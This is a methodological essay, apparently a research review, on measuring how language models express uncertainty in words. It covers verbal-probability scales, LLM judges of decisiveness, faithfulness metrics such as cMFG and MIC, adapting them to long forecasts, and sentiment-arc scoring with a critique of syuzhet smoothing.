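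It is less clear whether the upward bias is worse for negative words. The abstract mentions the bias only for negative expressions, but in the body of the paper, both negative and positive ones are clearly above the human averages (p < .01). The bias was larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable" by an average of 2.1 points (median 0.9). This difference was right at the usual threshold for significance in one test (p = 0.05) and just missed it in another (p = 0.067). It was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The researchers call it "suggestive rather than established", which is a more reliable description than the abstract's.

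Asking for explanations made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd failures. When gpt-oss-20b had to explain its number for "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, and in one trial it answered 1%. GPT-5.4 nano gave "impossible" a 90% chance at least once. These failures are a reason to read some of the explanations when asking a model to justify its scores.

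#### From number to word and back

A model could give sensible numbers for words and still choose its own words badly. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or phrase for each. In a separate query, they asked the model what number that phrase stood for. They repeated this five times for each number. If a model turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 72, its error would be 8 points.

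The average error needs something to compare it with. A model that always ended up at 50 would have an average error of 25 points without paying any attention to the input. At the other end, some error is unavoidable if a model only uses a few round numbers. Suppose it uses k evenly spaced values. Each value then has to cover a stretch of 100/k points, and a random number lies, on average, a quarter of that stretch away from the middle. The lowest achievable average error is therefore

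Lowest average error = 25 / k

GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its error could not have been lower than 1.7 points. Its actual error was 4.5, the lowest of the 19 models. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B) had errors above 25, so always answering 50 would have given a lower error. According to the paper's introduction, a small group of models did no better than chance, but the paper's test clearly supports this only for Mistral-7B. The result for Llama 3 8B is borderline, and GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-14B showed some link between the number they received and the one they returned.

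Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability behind a model's "unlikely", because the model assigns the word a higher number than they do. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" might feel safer than the model's estimate justifies. This warning assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to interpret them. The round-trip results make that plausible for the larger models, at least for single words in a short query. But nobody in the study wrote or read a forecast, and a chat model may choose "unlikely" in a long answer for reasons that have little to do with a number.

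The human benchmark pools studies from 1990 or earlier, and people may read some of the words differently now. The researchers also used one fixed wording for each prompt, so part of the bias could come from the wording.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Forecasts rarely use probability words one at a time. "It seems possible that prices will probably fall" has three markers, and adding or averaging their values may not give the number a reader would take from the sentence. To address this, researchers have tried building a lexicon, a table that lists a range of readings for each phrase, or asking a language model to score the whole sentence.

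In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon that gives each phrase a distribution of confidence scores. Language models supplied the phrases, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each phrase, another model wrote 20 sentences based on plain statements such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per phrase.

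The researchers summarised the scores for each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β:

Mean = α / (α + β)

Concentration = α + β

The mean is the average score, and the concentration measures how tightly the scores cluster around the mean. For example, a phrase with invented values of α = 20 and β = 20 has a mean of 0.5, and nearly all of its scores fall between about 0.35 and 0.65. A phrase with α = 2 and β = 2 also has a mean of 0.5, but its scores spread over most of the scale. A table with one number per phrase would treat the two as equal, although only the first reliably means "about even".

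This is a good way to store disagreement, but the disagreement in this lexicon is among three models, not people. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers clustered much more tightly than people's, so the curves may be too narrow. The three scorers (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) are also small models from the same families as three of the four models that did worst in the round-trip test. Yeh and colleagues partly compensated by giving the scorers some human ratings of common phrases as a guide.

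#### How an LLM judge scores decisiveness

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores text. It can score a sentence from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, which is how confident the sentence sounds to a reader. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such a judge on answers to multiple-choice exam questions, adapting an approach by Yona and colleagues.

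A program deletes the separate line in which the answering model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, so that the judge, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, can't copy it. The judge then receives the question and the rest of the answer. It is instructed to return one number for how certain the answering model is that its answer is true, using only the text and paying special attention to hedges. An answer that avoids the question should get 0.

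The prompt also contains four scored examples about an episode of a television series. An answer that puts "I think" before the name of the episode gets 0.8. One that adds "I'm not really sure about this" and "may" gets 0.6. A flat statement that it was either the first or the second episode gets 0.5, and saying that one doesn't know which episode the question is about gets 0.

The 0.5 is surprising because that answer contains no words of doubt. It scores below an openly unsure answer because it leaves two options open. If the judge applied the same rule to forecasts, "employment will fall by 20% to 40%" could score lower than "I think employment will fall by 30%", even though the range might be the more careful prediction. The score would then mix the vagueness of a claim with doubt about whether it is true.

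A page-long forecast needs an extra step before any of this, because it makes many claims with different degrees of confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model first splits each response into single assertions. It also ties its decisiveness scale to a 2022 review by Vogel and colleagues of how people read 35 common expressions. (The paper needs the scores in order to compare a model's wording with the model's own confidence.)

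#### Do judges agree with people?

Tao and colleagues tested their judge on every combination of 13 hedging phrases, 30 names and 20 everyday statements, 7,800 sentences in all. Its scores rose in the right order from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", but they report no measure of how closely the scores matched human ones. In the test, the judge also rated how probable the statement was from the speaker's point of view, whereas in use it rates how certain the speaker sounds.

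Yeh and colleagues compared their three scorers with people, using statements that human raters had already scored for confidence. The correlation was 0.85, both for the scores and for their rank order. That is high given how much people disagree, but it may overstate the method's accuracy because the human ratings that the scorers were given as a guide came from the same benchmark as the test. Some of the everyday statements that Tao and colleagues used were short predictions, such as another round of layoffs by mid-July, but each was a single sentence with one hedge, which is easier to score than a page of prose.

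The prompt that Yeh and colleagues gave their scorers could also be hard to apply to forecasts, because a sentence such as "There is not enough evidence to predict this" fits two conflicting instructions. Scorers were to rate a sentence towards 100 if it firmly declined to answer for lack of information, and towards 0 if it declined to answer at all.

### One sentence scored both ways

Passage A's only verbal probability is in the sentence "It is likely that regulation will struggle to keep pace." To score it with a lexicon, a researcher would look up "likely". Suppose the entry is a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6 (invented values). The mean is 14/20, or 0.70, and about 95% of readings of the word fall between 0.5 and 0.9. The researcher would therefore score the sentence as roughly a 70% chance that regulation will struggle to keep pace.

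Nobody has run Tao's judge on this sentence, but a score of about 0.8 would be consistent with the judge's examples. The sentence gives only one outcome and has one mild hedge, like the example answer with "I think".

The two numbers are close, but the lexicon value is the likelihood of an event, while the judge's score is confidence in a statement. If "likely" were changed to "unlikely", the lexicon's value would drop steeply, perhaps to 0.2, because the sentence would then mean that regulators will probably keep up. The judge's score should hardly change, because the writer would sound just as sure as before.

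Some invented sentences about a law on AI-related layoffs separate the two further:

| Sentence | Likelihood of the law | Confidence in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Congress will certainly pass the law. | High | High |
| It is certainly unlikely that Congress will pass the law. | Low | High |
| My guess is that the law is very likely to pass, but I haven't followed the debate. | High | Low |

A program that looks up a value for each marker and averages them fails badly on "certainly unlikely". If "certainly" is 0.95 and "unlikely" is 0.20, the average is about 0.58, which would mean Congress is slightly more likely than not to pass the law. No reader would conclude that from the sentence.

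Belem and colleagues cite evidence that listeners also confuse how confident a speaker is with how probable the speaker thinks the event is. They also cite a 2016 study by Ülkümen and colleagues, which found that small changes in wording affect how people interpret such statements. People took "I am almost certain" to be mainly about what the speaker knows, and "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance in the world.

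It isn't clear whether the lexicon by Yeh and colleagues measures how probable an event is or how firmly a sentence is stated. Their scorers rated how confident a sentence sounded. For "It is unlikely to rain tomorrow", a scorer could give a low number because rain is improbable or a high one because the sentence is quite firm. With "probably" or "I think", the two readings mostly coincide. Researchers using such a lexicon on forecasts should check the negative entries by hand.

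Passage B, the invented forecast with percentages, has the opposite problem. "Employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30% from its 2025 level (60%)" states its likelihood exactly. Tao and colleagues' program would leave the "(60%)" in place, because it removes only a number labelled as the model's confidence. Their prompt has no instruction for odds inside a sentence, so the judge might ignore them and score the firm "will" close to 1, or copy them and return 0.6. The simplest solution is to record two numbers for each claim, the stated likelihood and the decisiveness of the wording, and to leave the likelihood blank if the text gives none.

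### When the claim affects the score

A judge is supposed to score the wording and ignore whether it believes the claim. Belem and colleagues found that models had trouble with this. They repeated their experiment with the same 14 expressions attached to 60 statements about common knowledge, some true and some false. The speaker's confidence didn't depend on whether the statement was true, so the models should have given each expression the same number either way.

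For the six best models, the average score was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap overall. On another 400 statements, nine of the ten models again scored true statements higher, by between 6 and 17 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may well have changed. Petridis and colleagues tested words without any statement attached, so their results can't show whether it has.

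The researchers also give an example closer to how people use chat models. They asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Most people would welcome this difference, but it is wrong as a measurement of the wording because both passages used the same word.

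A judge model can have strong associations about which forecasts are plausible, even though nobody knows yet which are true, and these associations may affect its confidence scores. If it rates rapid automation as unlikely, it might score "AI agents will probably do most bookkeeping by 2030" as less confident than "AI agents will probably do some bookkeeping by 2030", although both use "probably". A study comparing bold forecasts with cautious ones would then find a difference in confidence that came from the judge.

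Hedges can also cause the opposite error, by affecting a judgement that should be about the content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took answers to 2,000 trivia-style questions and used GPT-4o to add phrases of certainty or uncertainty without changing the facts. Five judge models, given the correct answer to each question, then marked each answer right or wrong.

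| Judge | Correct answers marked right, no added phrase | Same answers with a phrase of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

These figures are for correct answers written by GPT-4. Llama-3-8B rejected about half of them when they expressed uncertainty. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged, including some that were wrong. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed, from 87.3% without added phrases to 87.0% with phrases of uncertainty.

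In a comparison of two GPT models, the judge preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added phrases of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers. Changing the judge's instructions reduced the drop somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

Larger judges were generally less affected, and all five are now old, so current ones may do better. A judge should react to hedges when it scores decisiveness, but not when it marks answers right or wrong. Forecast researchers therefore take a risk if they ask one judge for several scores in the same query, such as decisiveness, plausibility and quality. A few uses of "may" could lower all three scores, and the researchers might conclude that hedged forecasts are worse.

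Separate queries would reduce that risk. A researcher can also test a judge directly by swapping the claim in a forecast for a more or less surprising one while keeping the hedges, which should not change the decisiveness score. Changing the hedges while keeping the original claim should change it.

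## Whether a model's wording matches its own confidence

A judge can score how confident a forecast sounds, but the model that wrote it may be much more or less certain than it sounds. Asking the model how sure it is just produces more text, which could be as unreliable as the hedges in the original answer. Researchers therefore often ask the original question many times and check whether the answers agree. If a model writes that a singer was certainly born in 1961 but gives other years half the time, its wording greatly overstates its confidence.

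Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this comparison into a score for faithfulness. It measures how closely decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence, an estimate of the model's own confidence from repeated answers. The calculation has five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A judge model splits the answer into assertions. If the answer states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961", it contains two.
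3. The judge scores each assertion for decisiveness, here the probability that a reader would give the assertion, going only by the text.
4. The model answers the same question another 20 times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
5. The judge checks each new answer against the assertion. "August 4, 1961" is compatible with "1961", but "1962" contradicts it.

The scores are then

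Intrinsic confidence = 1 − (new answers that contradict the assertion / all new answers)

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where n is the number of assertions in the original answer. (A sentence in the paper describes confidence as the share of answers that do contradict the assertion, but the formula that follows it is the right way round.)

Suppose a model writes that a trade union was "probably" founded in 1908, and the judge gives this a decisiveness score of 0.7. Of the 20 new answers, 12 agree with 1908 and 8 give other years. Intrinsic confidence is 12/20, or 0.6, so the gap is 0.1 and faithfulness is 0.9. If the model had stated the year without hedging, decisiveness would have been 1, the gap 0.4 and faithfulness 0.6. Needless hedging also lowers the score, since "probably" would have left a gap of 0.3 if all 20 answers had agreed.

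A gap of 0.1 on a single assertion means very little, and the score becomes informative only over many answers. If a model gives compatible answers 60% of the time in the long run, a batch of 20 can easily put its estimated confidence anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Averaging over levels of confidence

A plain average of faithfulness is a poor way to compare models. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its intrinsic confidence. It might score 0.95 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones.

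Yona and colleagues deal with this by using conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results:

cMFG = (1/10) × Σ (average faithfulness in bin b)

Each bin counts equally, however many answers fall into it, so a model can't get a high score just because it is sure of most answers. A model that never hedges has a faithfulness of about 0.05 in the lowest-confidence bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95. These average 0.5, which is why researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence. A model whose wording matches its confidence perfectly scores 1.

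That baseline is too low for models that do hedge. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, whatever its confidence, then

cMFG = 0.5 + d × (1 − d)

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (always certain) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (such as "I think" before every answer) | 0.66 |
| 0.5 (half-sure of everything) | 0.75 |

In all three rows, the wording is independent of the model's confidence. The score of 0.5 that Yona and colleagues also give for choosing decisiveness at random is correct only if the choice is between complete certainty and none. Choosing any level from 0 to 1 with equal chance would score about 0.67. If a model never hedges and scores 0.5, its wording doesn't reflect its uncertainty, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model hedges where it is less confident. A fairer baseline would be the cMFG recalculated after shuffling the model's own decisiveness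 scores among its answers.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, which contains real user queries. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and expressed no uncertainty, even when they gave different answers to the same question asked repeatedly.

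Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4 from 0.58 to 0.63 on PopQA and lowered Gemini Ultra to 0.53. In two of the best combinations, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, so much of the improvement may have come from the models hedging more often, whether or not they were less confident in those answers.

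The scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Refusals rose from 1% under the standard prompt to 10% when the prompt asked for hedging. If a forecaster often replied "nobody can know", its score would therefore exclude those replies, although they may be its most honest ones.

All these models are now old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 but reports no new measurements for that range, so it isn't clear how well it describes the latest systems. A model could also reach that range by putting the same mild hedge on everything.

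#### Changing the prompt

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. When the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the range to 0.50–0.62. The wording of the request made little consistent difference.

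They also changed how decisiveness and confidence are scored. On 300 short answers with added hedges, the 2024 method's decisiveness scores correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their new method. This casts some doubt on the exact 2024 figures for hedged answers. The finding that models didn't hedge without being asked is less affected, because anyone could check it by reading the answers.

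The MetaFaith method uses a language model to draft a system prompt, the standing instructions that the answering model receives before the question. The most effective version describes the answering model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The method raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with not asking for uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request for it. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

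To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the hedging examples. The scores below are for PopQA:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
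| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The description helps, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but the hedging examples account for about half of the gain in Gemini and more than half in the other three models. GPT-4o mini's cMFG score of 0.75 is exactly what a model would get by sounding half-sure of every answer. Its answers may have been much better than that, but cMFG alone can't show whether they were.

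#### Changing the model

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces faithful uncertainty tuning, which trains a model to hedge according to how consistent its answers are. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and calculated how often the other samples contradicted each answer. They then added a hedge to match the resulting confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and trained the model on its own hedged answers. They didn't label which answers were correct, because the aim was to change how the model expresses doubt without changing its answers.

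The three trained models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their PopQA scores rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 with hedges worked into the sentence, and 0.59–0.73 with a separate sentence added at the end, such as "It is likely". Asking the original models to hedge gave 0.55–0.59. The largest model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

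This improvement is more convincing than MetaFaith's because the paper reports how often the largest model used each hedge. Shuffling those hedges at random among the answers would give a cMFG of about 0.63, with each phrase set to the midpoint of its range. The actual score was 0.78, so the model must have matched many of its hedges to its confidence.

On PopQA, this model labeled more than half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered in one sample that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. The hedge is faithful, because the model rarely gives that name, but "I don't know" would be much more useful.

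A model's hedges can also match its confidence even when its answers are wrong. The researchers warn that a tuned model can still be confidently wrong. Whether hedges help predict accuracy needs a separate test.

### Does a marker mean the same thing each time?

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a hedge means what people usually take it to mean. A model could instead use hedges consistently but with different meanings. For example, it might write "perhaps" before answers that it gives almost every time it is asked. This would mislead readers, but a researcher could learn what the model's hedges indicate and interpret them accordingly.

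Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each marker, they calculated marker internal confidence (MIC), the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

Here E is the marker, S is the number of sentences that contain it, and conf(s) is the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence s. If "I think" appeared in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its MIC would be their average, 0.7. The study used only markers that appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

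They calculated each MIC on one set of questions, then measured how far it was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The new sentences came either from the same dataset or from a different one:

| Model | Average error within a task | Average error across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |

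An error of 0.26 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. It could turn a confidence of 0.7 into 0.44 or 0.96. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much lower errors, but Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks. The MICs of its markers barely differed, so its choice of hedge revealed little about its confidence.

Even if the numbers shift, a model might keep its markers in the same order, with "probably" always above "possibly". Liu and Cohan measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order on every dataset and 0 means no relation. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, but only 0.27 when they excluded sentences without a hedge. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Most of the apparent consistency in these two models came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. This wasn't true of Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, whose score hardly changed (0.77 to 0.78).

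A marker's MIC also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. The word "likely" may therefore reflect more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

Liu and Cohan also found that a MetaFaith-style prompt made the MICs of different markers more alike in all four models they tried it on. The relative spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the suspicion that such prompts work partly by making models hedge more in general, although cMFG and MIC measure different things.

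A researcher scoring forecasts would be safer estimating a separate hedge scale for each topic and testing it on forecasts it wasn't built from. A scale built from trivia questions shouldn't be applied to essays about AI, and even one scale for all AI forecasts is risky, because "likely" may reflect different levels of confidence in a paragraph about chip supply and one about legislation. Where there are too few forecasts to build and test separate scales, the researcher could compare hedged sentences with unhedged ones, since that distinction held up best.

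### What carries over to forecasts

These studies mostly used short questions with known answers, and none tested forecasts, but part of the method should still work on forecasts. Suppose a model is asked the same question 20 times and writes "Congress will pass the law" in 12 answers and "Congress will not pass the law" in the other 8. Either sentence alone would hide the model's doubt, whether or not the law passes.

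But agreement among a model's answers isn't evidence that the forecast is right. A model could predict in all 20 answers that the law will fail, sound certain each time and get a faithfulness of 1. The forecast would still be wrong if the law passed. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors in factual answers "honest mistakes". They also cite evidence that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to make it more overconfident. An assistant might therefore repeat a forecast because of how its developer trained it, rather than because the evidence is strong.

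Forecasts with stated odds cause a different problem. Passage B, one of the invented forecasts from the first section, gives a 60% chance that employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30%. If the model repeats that forecast, including the 60%, in all 20 new answers, none of them contradicts the passage and the intrinsic confidence is 1. A reader who trusts the passage would give the event a probability of 0.6, so the passage's decisiveness by the 2024 definition is also 0.6. Faithfulness is then only 0.6, although the model gave the same precise probability every time.

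The method fails here because it treats agreement between answers as the probability of the event. For a factual question, disagreement usually reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. But a forecaster can know a subject very well and still give 60%, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet. Someone forecasting a fair coin flip should give heads a 50% chance every time, so the answers would agree completely even though the outcome is uncertain.

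Yona and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a single confidence score can't show whether a model is unsure because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. In forecasts, the event itself is also uncertain, and more knowledge may not remove that uncertainty.

#### Different texts that don't contradict each other

Long forecasts make it harder to tell whether two answers agree. A model asked twice how AI will change work by 2030 may write one essay about bookkeepers and another about hospitals. The 2024 formula would give every claim in the first essay a confidence of 1 because the second essay doesn't contradict any of them, even though it doesn't confirm any of them either.

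Liu and colleagues use a rule that works better for longer answers, because it doesn't require each answer to make the same assertions in the same order. Their judge decides whether a new answer supports an assertion. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "n/a" as 0.5. The result for a long forecast still depends heavily on how the judge treats a text that doesn't mention the claim.

Suppose a model writes 20 new essays after predicting that employment of bookkeepers will fall. Six of the essays agree, four predict no fall and ten don't mention bookkeepers:

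| How to count the ten essays that don't mention the claim | Intrinsic confidence |
|---|---|
| As not contradicting it | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| As not supporting it | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| As half support | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| Leave them out | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The last rule is the most sensible, but it leaves only ten essays. It also mixes how often the model raises a subject with what it predicts when it does. A vivid but minor detail might appear in only one essay out of 20, which would leave nothing to compare it with.

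Vague claims are hard to contradict. Almost any essay about AI and work would be compatible with Passage A's claim that "AI agents may transform office work by 2030", so the claim's intrinsic confidence would be close to 1, and "may" would count as needless hedging.

### A version for long forecasts

A version for long forecasts would need to test individual claims rather than whole essays. A researcher would first split the forecast into claims, each with its event, date and threshold, and take out any hedges and odds to score separately. A person should check a sample of the results, because a judge can easily change a claim by dropping a condition, for example by shortening "If Congress does nothing, unemployment will double" to "unemployment will double".

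The next step is to turn each claim into a neutral question and put it to the model about 20 times, each time in a new conversation without the original essay. A question such as "Will US employment of bookkeepers be at least 30% lower at the end of 2030 than in 2025?" makes the model address the claim, which mostly removes the problem of unmentioned subjects. If the claim depends on a condition, the question has to include it.

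Half of these conversations could ask for a plain yes or no and the other half for a probability. The yes-or-no answers show whether a flat prediction in the essay hides disagreement. The average probability shows whether the essay's odds are typical of the model, and the spread shows how stable the model's view is. A model that answers 55%, 60% and 65% has a much steadier view than one that answers 20%, 60% and 100%, although both average 60%.

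For Passage B's employment claim, an average near 60% with a small spread would mean that the bracketed figure fairly matches the model's view. An average of 35% would mean that the essay overstates the model's confidence. The researcher could compare verbal hedges with the average in the same way, using a range of values for each phrase. For a claim like Passage A's "may transform", the researcher would first have to invent a definition of "transform". If different reasonable definitions lead to very different answers, it is better to give the claim no score.

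The question can influence the answers too. A model might give a probability when asked, even if it used nothing like it when writing the essay. Rewording the question and reversing it ("Will employment stay above that level?") would show how much the result depends on the wording. The probabilities for the original and reversed questions should add up to about 100%.

A model may hedge out of habit rather than in response to its own doubt. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that models may learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. A simple test for this would include some nearly certain events, such as the United States holding a presidential election in 2028. If the model hedges those as heavily as its forecasts about bookkeepers, its hedges aren't tracking its confidence.

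The cost is manageable. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, using GPT-5 to score about 1,000 short answers, with 20 samples for each, cost around $25. At the same rate, judging 100 essays with ten claims each would cost about $25. Generating the answers and splitting the essays into claims would cost extra. Checking by hand that the claims keep the essays' meaning would probably take the most effort.

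## Scoring tone and endings

Valence is how positive or negative a text's tone is, or how good or bad the events it describes are. Researchers usually measure tone with sentiment analysis, which gives each sentence or passage a score from negative to positive. To find out whether chat models end their forecasts hopefully, a researcher has to score the ending separately and compare it with the rest of the text.

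### Three ways to score a sentence

The oldest tools look words up in a list. VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for social-media posts, uses words that people rated from −4 to +4. It adds up the ratings in a sentence, adjusts for things like negation, and squeezes the total x into the range from −1 to +1:

Compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

"The book was good" scores 0.44 because "good" has a rating of 1.9. The program multiplies that rating by −0.74 in "The book was not good", which lowers the score to −0.34. Word ratings that total 20 give a score of 0.98, so nearly any long, mildly cheerful text would score close to 1. Essays therefore need scoring sentence by sentence.

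SO-CAL, which Taboada and colleagues described in 2011, rates words from −5 to +5. Negation shifts a word's rating four points towards the opposite sign, so "terrific" gets +5 and "not terrific" gets +1 rather than −5. SO-CAL also gives no score to sentiment words that follow "if" or a modal verb, since "this should have been a great film" isn't praise. Forecasts contain many modal verbs, so this rule would affect them more than most texts.

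Like the hedge detectors described earlier, a trained classifier learns from labelled texts. It can learn that "long" is bad for a queue and good for battery life, but a classifier trained on film reviews may do badly on forecasts.

An LLM judge can follow instructions such as "score the writer's tone, not the subject", but small differences between its scores may mean little. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) compared a judge's scores at successive points in stories with readers' ratings. When two scores were less than 10 points apart on a scale of 100, readers' responses were hard to tell apart. Gaps of more than 20 points agreed well with people's preferences. Those scores measured how readers respond to stories, so the thresholds may differ for the tone of forecasts.

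### From scores to an arc

The scores of successive sentences, or of longer stretches called windows, form an arc. Three numbers summarise the parts of it that matter here:

Mean valence = (1/n) × Σ vᵢ

Ending valence = average of vᵢ over the ending

Lift = ending valence − average of vᵢ over the rest

Here n is the number of sentences and vᵢ is the score of sentence i. The ending can be the last tenth of the text or the last paragraph. In a very short text, the last tenth rounds up to one sentence.

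Passage A, the invented forecast about office work from the first section, is short enough to score by hand. Suppose the word list gives −1 to each negative word and +1 to each positive one:

| Sentence in passage A | Sentiment words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents may transform office work by 2030. | none | 0 |
| Some experts believe that job losses could be significant, although others disagree. | losses, disagree | −2 |
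| It is likely that regulation will struggle to keep pace. | struggle | −1 |
| Still, with careful choices, society can build a future that benefits everyone. | careful, benefits | +2 |

The mean valence is −0.25, so the passage looks slightly gloomy overall. The ending valence is +2 and the other three sentences average −1, which gives a lift of 3.

Passage B, the one with percentages, has "fall", "layoffs" and "displaced" in its last three sentences. Its last sentence scores −1 and the sentences before it average −0.67, so its lift is −0.33. The last sentence is "Most displaced bookkeepers will earn less in their next job". A word list that counts "earn" as positive would raise that sentence's score to 0 and the lift to +0.67. The passage would then appear to end more positively, even though the sentence is bad news for bookkeepers.

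### How windows and smoothing change an arc

The lift also depends on where the ending starts:

| Ending of passage A | Ending valence | Rest | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last sentence | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Last two sentences | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Last paragraph | −0.25 | none | undefined |

The last row has no lift because the passage is a single paragraph. Smoothing can also hide the hopeful ending. A three-sentence moving average gives only two values for passage A, −1 and −0.33, so the arc rises but stays negative.

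A dispute among literary scholars shows how much damage smoothing can do. In 2015 Matthew Jockers released syuzhet, a software package that scores the sentences of a novel and smooths the scores into a curve. He believed he had used it to find six or seven basic plot shapes. To smooth the scores, the package used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of scores as a sum of waves, and then a low-pass filter, which keeps only the slowest waves.

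In *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*, Swafford warned that the software "does not work as advertised". According to *Syuzhet Sentiment Analysis* (2015), one of her objections was that the filter can add "ringing artifacts", ripples in the curve that don't come from the text. An earlier complaint was that the filter lost too much information, and Jockers had replied that losing information is the point of smoothing.

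That is a fair reply to a complaint about lost detail, but Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, identified a more serious error. Fourier waves repeat, so the method treats a novel's last sentence as if the first sentence followed it, which pulls the two ends of the curve together. When Schmidt gave the package an artificial plot that rose steadily from −5 to +5, it produced a wave. In his test on every State of the Union address since 1960, ordinary smoothing showed some speeches becoming happier or sadder, but the package's curves ended almost where they had started.

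This error is especially bad for measuring lift. A straight rise from −5 to +5 has an ending valence of 4.5, averaged over its last tenth, and a lift of 5. If the filter keeps only the three slowest waves, the ending valence falls to about 2.6 and the lift to about 2.9. The smoothed curve ends at 0, although the true final score is +5.

In April 2015 Jockers accepted that the curves were too distorted to trust. Underwood (2015) had argued in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet* that Syuzhet was a tool for exploring data, so there was no thesis to test. The claim that models end their forecasts more hopefully than they begin them is a testable thesis, however, and a badly smoothed curve could give the wrong answer.

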